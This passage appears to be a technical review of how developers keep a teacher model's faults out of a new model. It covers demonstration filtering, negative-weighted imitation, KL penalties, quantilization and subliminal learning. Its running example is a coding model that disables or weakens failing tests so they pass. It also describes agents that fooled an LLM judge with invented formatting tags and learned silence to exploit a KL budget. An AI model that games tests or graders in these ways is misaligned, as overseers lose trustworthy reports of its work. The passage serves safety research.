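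Deleting a whole demonstration is wasteful if only part of it is wrong. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) divides each demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up an object, putting it in a drawer and closing the drawer, and gives each subtask a weight of 0 or 1. The method needs no labels because it assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones and treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of error.

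The method first trains a network to predict the demonstrated actions, while lowering the weight of demonstrations whose actions, path or end point differ from the rest. It then uses the Mahalanobis distance to compare each subtask with the same subtask in the demonstrations that kept a high weight. This distance measures how many standard deviations an example lies from the average, accounting for features that vary together. For example, if grip height is the only feature and the high-weight demonstrations grip a cup 10 cm above the table on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a grip at 14 cm has a distance of 4. The method deletes the subtasks with the largest average distances, and the developer chooses how many to delete.

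The team tested this on a real robot arm with 40 good demonstrations and 20 in which two of the researchers imitated common mistakes. The robot completed the whole drawer task in 70% of trials when the method removed bad subtasks, 45% when an earlier method removed whole demonstrations, and 15% when it trained on all the data.

The gap is probably exaggerated. Training on exactly the 40 good demonstrations also gave only 15%, which is hard to explain given that an imperfect method of removing whole bad demonstrations gave 45%. Both 15% figures come from only 20 trials. The differences were much smaller across four simulated tasks, where success rates averaged 65% with all the data, 71% after perfect removal of the bad demonstrations and 73% after removal of bad subtasks.

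The majority's behavior is a weak guide to safety because rare acts are not always wrong. In a coffee-making demonstration, the distance peaked when somebody nudged a coffee pod upright, which was unusual but corrected an earlier mistake. An emergency stop might look just as unusual. If most drivers in the data speed, the careful driver is the outlier. However, the method can accept more than one way of doing a task. In one test, 20 demonstrations showed a pot being lifted by the left handle, 20 showed it being lifted by the right handle, and 20 were faulty. The method's first stage identified all the faulty demonstrations and accepted the use of either handle.

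Sagheb and Losey correct the demonstrations instead of deleting them. Their method considers all actions within a chosen distance of the one the teacher showed, and looks for a simple, consistent policy within that range. In an air hockey task, it can learn to hit the puck every time from a teacher who sometimes narrowly misses. The method suits teachers who share one intention and make small errors. It would not correct a teacher who disables a test instead of making a repair, because the correct action would lie outside the range that the method considers.

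### Learning what to avoid

A weight of zero removes a demonstration from the training but does not teach the learner to avoid what it showed. A negative weight lowers the loss as the learner moves away from the bad act, but it can push the learner too far. In the bend example, if the slower drivers keep a weight of 1 each and the fast one gets −0.5, the learned speed is 26 km/h. With a weight of −1 it is −6 km/h, so the car reverses. At −2 or lower the loss has no minimum, and training would push the speed away from 90 km/h without limit.

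Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, found a way to move towards good demonstrations and away from bad ones that avoids this runaway. Let d be the distribution of situations and actions that the learner's policy produces, and let G and B be the same distributions for the good and bad demonstrations. Their method minimises

KL(d‖G) − α KL(d‖B),

where α sets how strongly the learner avoids the bad behaviour.

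Subtraction can cause trouble because it may destroy convexity. A convex loss curves upwards like a bowl, so any low point that training finds is the lowest one. Each KL divergence is convex in d, but the difference between two bowls can have several dips or no bottom. Writing out the terms shows when this one remains a bowl:

KL(d‖G) − α KL(d‖B) = (1 − α) Σ d ln d + Σ d (α ln B − ln G).

The second sum is linear in d and adds no curvature. The first curves upwards if α is less than 1, so the whole loss is convex as long as avoiding the bad demonstrations counts for less than imitating the good ones. The cancellation works because the curved part of KL divergence, d ln d, is the same whatever the demonstrations contain. Many other measures of distance lack this property, and with them, subtracting the term for the bad demonstrations can make the loss non-convex even when α is small.

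For a single decision with no later consequences, the best policy is

d ∝ (G / B^α)^(1/(1 − α)).

Suppose the good demonstrations repair the program after 90% of failed tests and disable the test after 10%, while the bad ones repair it after 20% and disable the test after 80%. With α = 0, the learner copies the good demonstrations and disables 10% of failed tests. With α = 0.5, it disables 0.3%. With α = 2, the loss is concave, with one local minimum at disabling no failed tests and another at disabling all of them. Training could therefore push a learner that already disabled more than 99.3% of failed tests towards disabling all of them.

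In most tasks an action also affects which situations come next, so Hoang and colleagues need a longer procedure. They train one classifier to distinguish the good demonstrations from the data as a whole, and another to distinguish the bad ones from the same data. Together the classifiers give every situation-action pair a score, which is high if the pair is typical of the good demonstrations and low if it is typical of the bad ones. The method then learns a value Q for each pair that also accounts for the scores of the pairs that follow.

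This step can also be unstable, because the loss includes an exponential of the learned values divided by 1 − α. If α is 0.8, an error of 2 in a value can multiply a term by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The team used the inequality eᵗ ≥ 1 + t to replace the exponential with a straight line that never lies above it. Capping the exponential instead also prevented numerical failures, but it made the policies worse. In the last step, the learner copies the data by behaviour cloning with weights of exp(Q/τ), where τ controls how much the values matter. None of these weights is negative, so training cannot diverge as it did on the bend.

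The team tested the method on 18 datasets from simulated walking robots, robotic hands and a kitchen robot. Each had one expert demonstration, 10 or 25 poor ones, and a large unlabelled set that mixed poor demonstrations with at least one from an expert. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches a reference expert.

| Method | Demonstrations used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | 2.9 |
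| Behaviour cloning | Unlabelled | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE, an earlier method for avoiding bad behaviour | Bad and unlabelled | 19.5 |
| ReCOIL, an earlier method for mixed data | Expert and unlabelled | 56.6 |
| Hoang and colleagues, without the bad set | Expert and unlabelled | 78.8 |
| Hoang and colleagues, full method | All three | 94.1 |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the use of labelled bad demonstrations. These added 15 points on average, but 58 on one robotic-hand dataset and less than one on another. With ten bad demonstrations, the method reached its best performance from a single good one, rather than the three to five it otherwise needed. The comparison with SafeDICE is less fair because SafeDICE was given no labelled expert demonstrations, only those mixed into the unlabelled set.

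The team also chose α separately for each dataset, between 0.2 and 0.8, and gave the method correct labels. More importantly, "bad" in these tests meant unskilled. Many of the bad demonstrations came from random or half-trained policies, and the scores measured how well the learner did the task. The results show that unskilled demonstrations can help a learner do a task better, but not whether they make it safer.

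### When the skilled demonstration is the dangerous one

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) studies data in which every demonstration does the task well but some break safety limits. A driver who runs red lights, for example, may reach the destination faster than a careful one. In the paper's six simulated tasks, robots had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit or reach goals without hitting hazards. Plain behaviour cloning on the mixed data earned high rewards but often broke the limits.

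Their method starts from a small set of demonstrations that somebody has labelled unsafe and a large unlabelled set. It trains a model to give each step a cost, so that an unsafe demonstration has a higher total than one from the unlabelled set. If the totals are C₁ and C₂, the model's estimate of the chance that the first is the more dangerous is

exp(C₁) / [exp(C₁) + exp(C₂)].

Totals of 3 and 1 give 88%. These comparisons are right on average, but they are sometimes wrong because some unlabelled demonstrations are as dangerous as the labelled ones. The learner then minimises the usual cloning loss plus a penalty for the long-run cost of its own actions. The method outperformed the best rival on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8 and still did the tasks well.

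It succeeds where a measure of skill would fail, because someone has identified the dangerous demonstrations for it. Every method in this section depends on some signal of which demonstrations are bad, and most of these signals would not reveal the older coding model's fault.

| Signal | Would it identify a disabled test? |
|---|---|
| Human scores | Only if the scorers inspect the program, because the report looks clean |
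| The learner's success | No, because disabling the test produces a pass |
| Disagreement with the majority | Perhaps, but not on tasks where disabling is the usual response |
| Feasibility | No, because disabling a test is easy |
| Labelled unsafe examples | Yes, if the examples include that way of disabling a test |

Labelled examples are the most promising of these signals, but there are few of them when a fault is rare. When Burnwal and colleagues reduced the unsafe set from 50 demonstrations to 5 in one task, performance gradually fell because the smaller sets covered fewer kinds of unsafe behaviour. If the older coding model disables a test in 2% of its tasks, a company would have to inspect about 250 tasks to find five examples. All five might involve deleting a test, which would teach the learner little about rewriting a test so that it checks less.

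Ten bad demonstrations were enough for Hoang and colleagues, partly because many were poor throughout and so contained many bad steps. But a dangerous act may take up only a moment of an otherwise excellent demonstration. Suppose a demonstration has 500 steps, of which 495 score 0.9 and five dangerous ones score 0.1. Its average is 0.892, so a method that judges demonstrations by their average score would almost certainly keep it. Labelling the whole demonstration as bad would wrongly count the 495 sound steps against the teacher.

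Labelling the dangerous steps by hand would solve this, but it takes far more work than labelling whole demonstrations. In *SafeMIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025) try to infer these steps with multiple instance learning, a technique for data in which a label applies to a whole collection but only some members are responsible for it. A step that appears often in unsafe demonstrations and rarely elsewhere is probably dangerous. But with only a few unsafe demonstrations, many harmless steps will fit that description by chance.

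## Holding a model close to a flawed reference model

A company that cannot find every bad demonstration may train the new model to imitate its teacher anyway, then correct it with reinforcement learning. During this second stage, a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was right after imitation. How much of the teacher's bad behavior remains depends on how the reward and the penalty combine.

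### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a response y, π(y) the probability under the policy in training, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is the average reward and the second is the penalty. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to every token. The penalty for each token is β times the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference give to that token.

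The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z.

Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so they sum to one. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, while a small β moves nearly all the probability to the responses with the highest reward.

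### Which unsafe acts survive

For any two responses a and b, dividing one solution by the other removes Z. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the result:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

If a and b earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay as they were in the reference model. So when an unsafe act earns as much reward as a safe one, the trained model keeps the reference model's odds of choosing the unsafe act over the safe one.

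Suppose the older coding model is the reference. After a failed test, it disables the test 10% of the time and otherwise tries to repair the program, but on hard tasks only half of its repairs work. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not.

| Response | Reward | Reference | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair that works | 1 | 45% | 63% | 81% |
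| Disabled test | 1 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Repair that fails | 0 | 45% | 23% | 1% |

Working repairs are 4.5 times as common as disabled tests in every column. But disabled tests become nearly twice as common overall, because the policy moves probability from failed repairs to the two responses that pass. This happens even though the reward never favours disabling a test over repairing the program.

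Training can remove the fault only if faulty responses earn a lower reward than the alternatives. Cutting an unsafe response's frequency from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million reduces its odds by a factor of about 10,000. Since ln 10,000 is about 9.2, its reward must be about 9.2β lower than that of the alternatives. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the necessary gap is 0.37 when β is 0.04, and 0.009 when β is 0.001. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses both weights in its experiments. If β is 0.3, the gap is 2.8, more than the whole reward range. These figures are only a guide to real training, because some algorithms rescale the rewards.

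With a small β, then, a modest reduction in reward is enough to suppress an unsafe act if the grader recognises it. The kind of mistakes the grader makes matters a great deal. If it misses one disabled test in ten at random, the average reward for disabling a test is 0.1 instead of 1, and with β at 0.04 the act practically disappears. But if it always misses one particular method, such as rewriting a test to check less, that method keeps its full reward and stays as likely relative to an honest repair as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

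By the same arithmetic, an unsafe response that starts at 1 in a million rises to about 1 in 100 if the reward scores it 9.2β higher than the rest. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty keeps cheating rare only if cheating is already rare in the reference model and the permitted KL divergence is small.

### Why real training departs from the formula

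The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied the difference in a model small enough that the probability of every possible answer could be calculated. The model had about 100,000 parameters and solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The team varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer.

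Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. According to the formula, that share should not change. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty cut the share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, with wide variation between runs. With a larger step size, the common wrong answer rose by 60 percentage points, while the separate ones still became rarer.

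This happens because training on one problem also changes the answers to others. A wrong answer becomes more likely with each problem where the checker accepts it and less likely with each problem where the checker rejects it. When Li and colleagues used a separate copy of the model for each problem, the share no longer depended on the number of problems where the checker accepted the same wrong answer.

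Disabling a test will get code to pass on almost any programming task, so it resembles the shared wrong answer. Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why cheating grew so much in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, since editing the test file worked on every one. Li and colleagues have not tested the idea on full-sized language models.

A KL penalty brings the result back towards the formula, which is not always an improvement. In the case with separate wrong answers, a β of 0.3 returned the wrong answers to their original share and lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 82%, so the penalty preserved a fault that training would otherwise have removed.

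### The case for staying close

Developers add the penalty mainly because the reward is flawed too. Where no program can check a response, they often use a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Those responses usually come from the reference model or one like it, so the training data includes few other kinds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce a narrow set of strange responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

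Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how much the penalty helps. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on school mathematics problems. In some runs a program compared the model's answers with the correct ones, and in others a small language model judged them. They then measured the true accuracy.

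| Model size and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the judge and no KL penalty, the larger model became almost unable to solve the problems, and the smaller one learned to fool the judge with many brackets and invented formatting tags. The penalty prevented the worst of this because the reference model almost never writes such things. With the program, which is much harder to fool, the penalty either made little difference or held the model back.

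The last column is for a method that uses no reference model. It penalises policies whose reward changes sharply when the weights change slightly, on the theory that a grader's mistakes tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a mistake that is broad and flat. Disabling tests may well be such a mistake, because there are many ways to do it and they all earn full reward.

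### The case for letting go

A penalty for unfamiliar responses discourages good ideas as well as bad ones. *CARE-RFT* (2026) points out that the penalty has no upper limit. As the probability the reference model gives a token approaches zero, the penalty for using that token overwhelms any reward, even though a new way of reasoning may need such tokens. In the paper's experiments, models trained without the penalty improved more in mathematics, but those trained with it stayed more factual and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

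Some developers have therefore dropped the penalty when training reasoning models. The best-known example is *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its designers argue that a model has to move far from where it started to learn to reason at length, so a restriction meant for small adjustments is unnecessary. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% when trained with a basic version of GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The designers credit this gain to other changes and do not report the effect of removing the penalty alone.

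DAPO still limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update, because it stops encouraging an increase once it reaches 28%. Such limits do not hold a model near its starting point, because the increases can compound over many updates. After 53 increases of 28%, a token that began at one in a million would have a probability of nearly one half.

Another approach keeps the penalty but moves the reference. ProRL, a 2025 method for unusually long training runs, replaces the reference with the current policy when progress stalls. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so after i rounds

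π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(i r(y)/β).

This is the same as a single round with the smaller weight β/i. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) reaches the same result and notes that responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Ten resets would therefore still leave working repairs 4.5 times as common as disabled tests. Resets make it easier to remove an act that the reward scores lower, since the reward gap needed to cut it to 1 in a million shrinks from 9.2β to 9.2β/i, but they make it equally easy for an overrated act to spread.

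In practice, resets do more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, and a separate reward model compared the summaries with ones people had written. A one-billion-parameter model won 62% of these comparisons when trained with a fixed reference and 78% when trained with resets. Lowering β while keeping the reference fixed did not do as well. The researchers attribute the gain to long training between resets, which led to policies whose reward was less sensitive to small changes in the weights. A different 1.5-billion-parameter model did not benefit.

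In 2026, whether developers keep the penalty depends largely on the kind of reward. Ackermann and colleagues report that recent work with rule-based rewards, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, has generally removed it, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. *Target Policy Optimization* found that without a penalty, GRPO's errors grew during training when the reward was rare, although the penalty there was for departing from a recent version of the policy, not from a fixed reference. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of a long training run but left the model much less accurate than the paper's own method did. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that stability also depends on how the penalty is estimated from samples. Some common methods gave stable training, while others led to partial or complete collapse.

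The new coding model needs a reward that detects disabled tests, whichever of these options the company chooses. Without one, keeping the penalty preserves the fault, and dropping it lets the model cheat more if cheating is the easiest way to pass. If the reward detects the fault, training can remove it more thoroughly with a weak penalty or none. The company could also phase out the teacher's influence.

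### When the reference imitates a trusted person

Suppose the company abandons the older model and trains a reference to imitate programmers who never disable tests. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can stay near this reference without staying near the programmers.

Let T be the programmers' policy, M the imitator and S the new model. The programmers never disable a test, but the imitator has seen too little data to rule this out, so it gives disabling a test a probability of 1%. KL(T‖M) is then ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the imitation is excellent. If the new model matches M and also disables 1% of tests, KL(S‖M) is zero. Yet KL(S‖T) is infinite, because the new model does something the programmers never do. Unlike distance on a map, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so S and T can both be close to M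 without S being close to T.

A fault that stayed at 1% might be tolerable, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns how much further a policy can go when something happens for the first time. The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which predicts by considering every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more at first. Each weight then changes according to how well its program predicts the demonstrators.

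Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x, and let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem states that once E happens, there is a policy that comes as close as we like to the maximum reward, and whose total KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(s) + d.

U is the reward function, s is a number that tells the program when its plan is good enough, and d is a small constant for the code that does the planning. The bound covers all the policy's later actions together, and it holds however well the demonstrators behaved. The proof has four steps:

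1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators, and write a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the reward.
2. The variant is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the variants together hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which keeps the KL divergence below Δ bits.

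If Δ were 20 bits, an invented figure, the divergence would be at most 13.9 nats, the unit used so far. With β at 0.04, the policy would lose at most 0.55 of reward, and only once, however long it went on collecting reward afterwards. It could also avoid any penalty before E happened by imitating people perfectly until then.

More demonstrations barely help, because simple new events keep occurring. For example, an agent's trillionth action is a new event, and a very short program can describe it. Cohen and colleagues show that as the data grow, the complexity of the simplest event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

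### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a tutor in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the pupil. After each of the pupil's replies, a small program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. The reference model was Mixtral itself. Each agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

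The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty messages. These usually drew empty replies, which the program rated as neutral, worth 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more of them. Most of the divergence came in the first few messages, because after several empty messages Mixtral itself predicts more, so continuing to send them used almost none of the budget. The agents with 10 nats did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's tutoring to that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

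A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make a pattern certain if the reference produces it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human tutors in the training data answered a pupil with repeated silence. If they are right, the agents stayed close to the imitator but moved much further from the people it imitated.

A small divergence per token can therefore be misleading. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 per token, yet it was enough to change the whole conversation. When the team doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total budget, the divergence per token halved, but the agents were silent no less often, and those with 20 nats were silent more often.

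This experiment supports only part of the theory. A simple, unhuman pattern added little KL divergence from Mixtral, and the agent learned it in training. But the theorem also relies on high-reward policies being simple in general, and silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. The theorem's imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which is impossible to compute, so no real model matches it. The theorem proves only that a high-reward policy exists within the KL limit, and current training may be too weak to find it. Such a policy is also dangerous only if the reward differs from what people want. The result is good reason not to treat a KL limit as a guarantee for a very capable agent, but it does not predict how often the limit will fail with today's models.

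Another measure of distance would not necessarily be safer. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities, is worse. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything that has zero probability under the reference. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

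### A penalty holds only where the developer measures it

Developers calculate the penalty on training prompts, but a model can change more on other prompts. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* when they tried to make a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, refuse harmful requests. During training, they added an instruction to refuse such requests and help with harmless ones, but they removed it for testing because users of a freely available model may not include it.

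For any one set of prompts, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the rate of unsafe responses:

change in unsafe rate ≤ √(KL/2),

where KL is the average divergence per response. A divergence of 0.02, for example, allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. But the inequality applies only to the prompts on which the developer measured the divergence. Latif and colleagues measured it with the safety instruction present, so their figure sets no limit on what the model does without it. Some changes to the weights hardly affect responses to the training prompts. They carry almost no penalty, however much they alter responses elsewhere.

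Their run with GRPO and a β of 0.04 looked stable. The average penalty term stayed below 0.0019 per token, and the reward on validation prompts rose for the first half of training. In ordinary chat, however, the model still gave unsafe responses 15.3% of the time, compared with 15.4% before training. It also solved 176 of 200 mathematics problems, down from 186, partly because it left more answers unfinished, though chance could explain that difference. Even on the training prompts, the inequality was of little use because responses averaged about 770 tokens. The divergence could therefore have been about 1.5 nats per response, which permits a change of more than 80 percentage points.

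Anchoring the weights does not depend on the choice of prompts. Latif and colleagues also trained the model with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and keep more of those that raise the reward. In ordinary chat, 13.8% of responses were unsafe without an anchor, compared with 9.9% when training pulled the weights towards their original values. Each figure comes from a single run. An anchor also gives no guarantee about behaviour unless somebody knows how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the weights, which the team did not measure.

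The company would face the same problem if it trained the new coding model mostly on tasks where no test fails. A small divergence on those tasks would be almost no evidence of what the model does after a test fails.

### Several reference models at once

A developer who trusts no single reference can use several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when the penalty is a weighted average of the KL divergences from each reference. With two references π₁ and π₂, and weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to 1, it is

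π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ × π₂(y)^α₂ × exp(r(y)/β).

The references combine through a geometric mean, so a low probability from one model pulls the result down sharply. Suppose the older coding model disables 10% of failed tests and a model from another developer disables 0.1%. With equal weights, the combined reference disables about 1%, whereas an ordinary average would give about 5%. If either model never disabled failed tests, the combined reference would never do so either.

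Adding a second reference model suppresses faults that only one of the two models has, but not faults they share, which is a serious limit if both developers rewarded their models for passing tests. It also suppresses skills that only one of the models has, although the reward can restore a useful skill that the combined reference has made rare.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2016, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as closely related to a KL penalty. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's responses by reward and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. This limits how much more likely any response can become. If q is 0.1, the limit is ten times the response's reference probability. A catastrophic response that the reference model gives once in a million times therefore happens at most once in 100,000, however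 high its reward. A KL penalty sets no such limit in advance, because the increase depends on the reward.

The limit is much less useful when the unsafe act is common. If the reference disables 10% of failed tests and the reward ranks this even slightly above an honest repair, the best tenth of its responses are all disabled tests, so a quantilizer sampling from that tenth always disables the test. Raising q to 0.5 would limit this to 20%, but the model would improve much less because it would be sampling from the better half of the reference's responses. Quantilization suits a reference that very rarely acts dangerously. If the reference is an imitator, the limit multiplies the imitator's own probability of a dangerous act, which may be far higher than the probability for the people it learned from.

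## Why deleting the bad examples often leaves the trait

Even if the company can identify and delete the rollouts in which the older coding model disabled a test, a new model trained on the rest may still learn to disable tests. Deletion worked in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where a computer could find every cheat. But in many other experiments, students have acquired a trait after researchers deleted every example of it that they could find. The teacher's remaining outputs can pass the trait on, even if they contain only numbers.

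### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that was not a plain list in the required format. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, then asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" This student chose owls much more often than it had before this training. The team uses the term "subliminal learning" for a student acquiring a teacher's trait from data unrelated in meaning to that trait.

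*Nature* published a later version of the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. The second group is needed because training on lists of numbers might change a model's answers about animals no matter which teacher wrote the lists.

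Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it misaligned, then had it write out its reasoning on mathematics problems. They kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through lists of numbers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

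The evidence suggests that the filter did not simply miss references to the trait. Language models asked to find the trait in the data could not do so reliably, and neither could the researchers when they read many of the lists. The best evidence is that lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on the trait to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a disguised reference to owls, both students should have been able to learn from it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both started from the same saved model.

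Such a trait may also persist over many generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed one harmless trait down ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained afresh from the same base model. The trait weakened sharply at the first generation and then very slowly. A measure of the trait based on the model's internal activity fell only from 0.587 to 0.575 between the eighth and tenth generations.

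### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The proof is short if we measure the student's error as the squared difference between its output and the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher's training changed the shared weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix that says how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, changes the student's weights by

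δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student's step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls through a small step that reduced some "owl loss", the student's step also reduces that loss or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

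Suppose a model has two weights, and the first controls how much it likes owls. The teacher's training changed these weights by (2, 1). The model's output on a number task depends slightly on the first weight and mostly on the second, with J = (0.1, 1). The teacher's output therefore differs from the student's by 1.2, and the student's step is proportional to (0.12, 1.2). This step mostly changes the second weight, but it also makes the student like owls slightly more.

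The guarantee applies to the teacher's change as a whole, not to each part of it. If J were (−0.1, 1), the student would still move towards the teacher overall, but its liking for owls would fall slightly. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer JΔ, so the student's step may point in any direction.

Cloud and colleagues confirmed the idea with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Their student learned to classify digits without training on images of digits or on the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

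### Steering vectors

The theorem does not fully explain the owl result. It covers one small training step, whereas real training takes many. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher was the original model with an extra instruction, so it had the same weights as the student.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that covers this case. A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. The team calculated a teacher's vector by averaging the difference that the instruction made:

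v = average of [activations with "You love cats" − activations with a neutral instruction].

They found that training on the teacher's lists shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the trait passed to the student. The trait did pass when they replaced the instruction with the vector. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

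The vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce, in a way peculiar to that model. The filter removes all the talk of cats but leaves the shift in the numbers. A student with the same internal structure can match that shift by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. A different model represents cats differently, so training it on the same numbers does not have this effect.

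This account also predicts which traits will pass to the student. Across 16 animals, the more effectively a vector could make the original model prefer an animal, the more strongly a student usually acquired that preference. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not acquire preferences for those animals.

Other experiments suggest that a single vector is not the whole mechanism. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students subliminally learned a counting skill. On counts from 11 to 15, which were not in the teacher's training data, one student was right 11.1% of the time, while the best steering vector scored 0.0%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that students of a steered teacher imitate its steering vector, but students of a teacher given an instruction do not. This conflicts directly with Blank and colleagues'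 account.

A finding about the training method may be more useful to developers. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only under low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights in three different models, the preference did not transfer.

### A trait without a teacher

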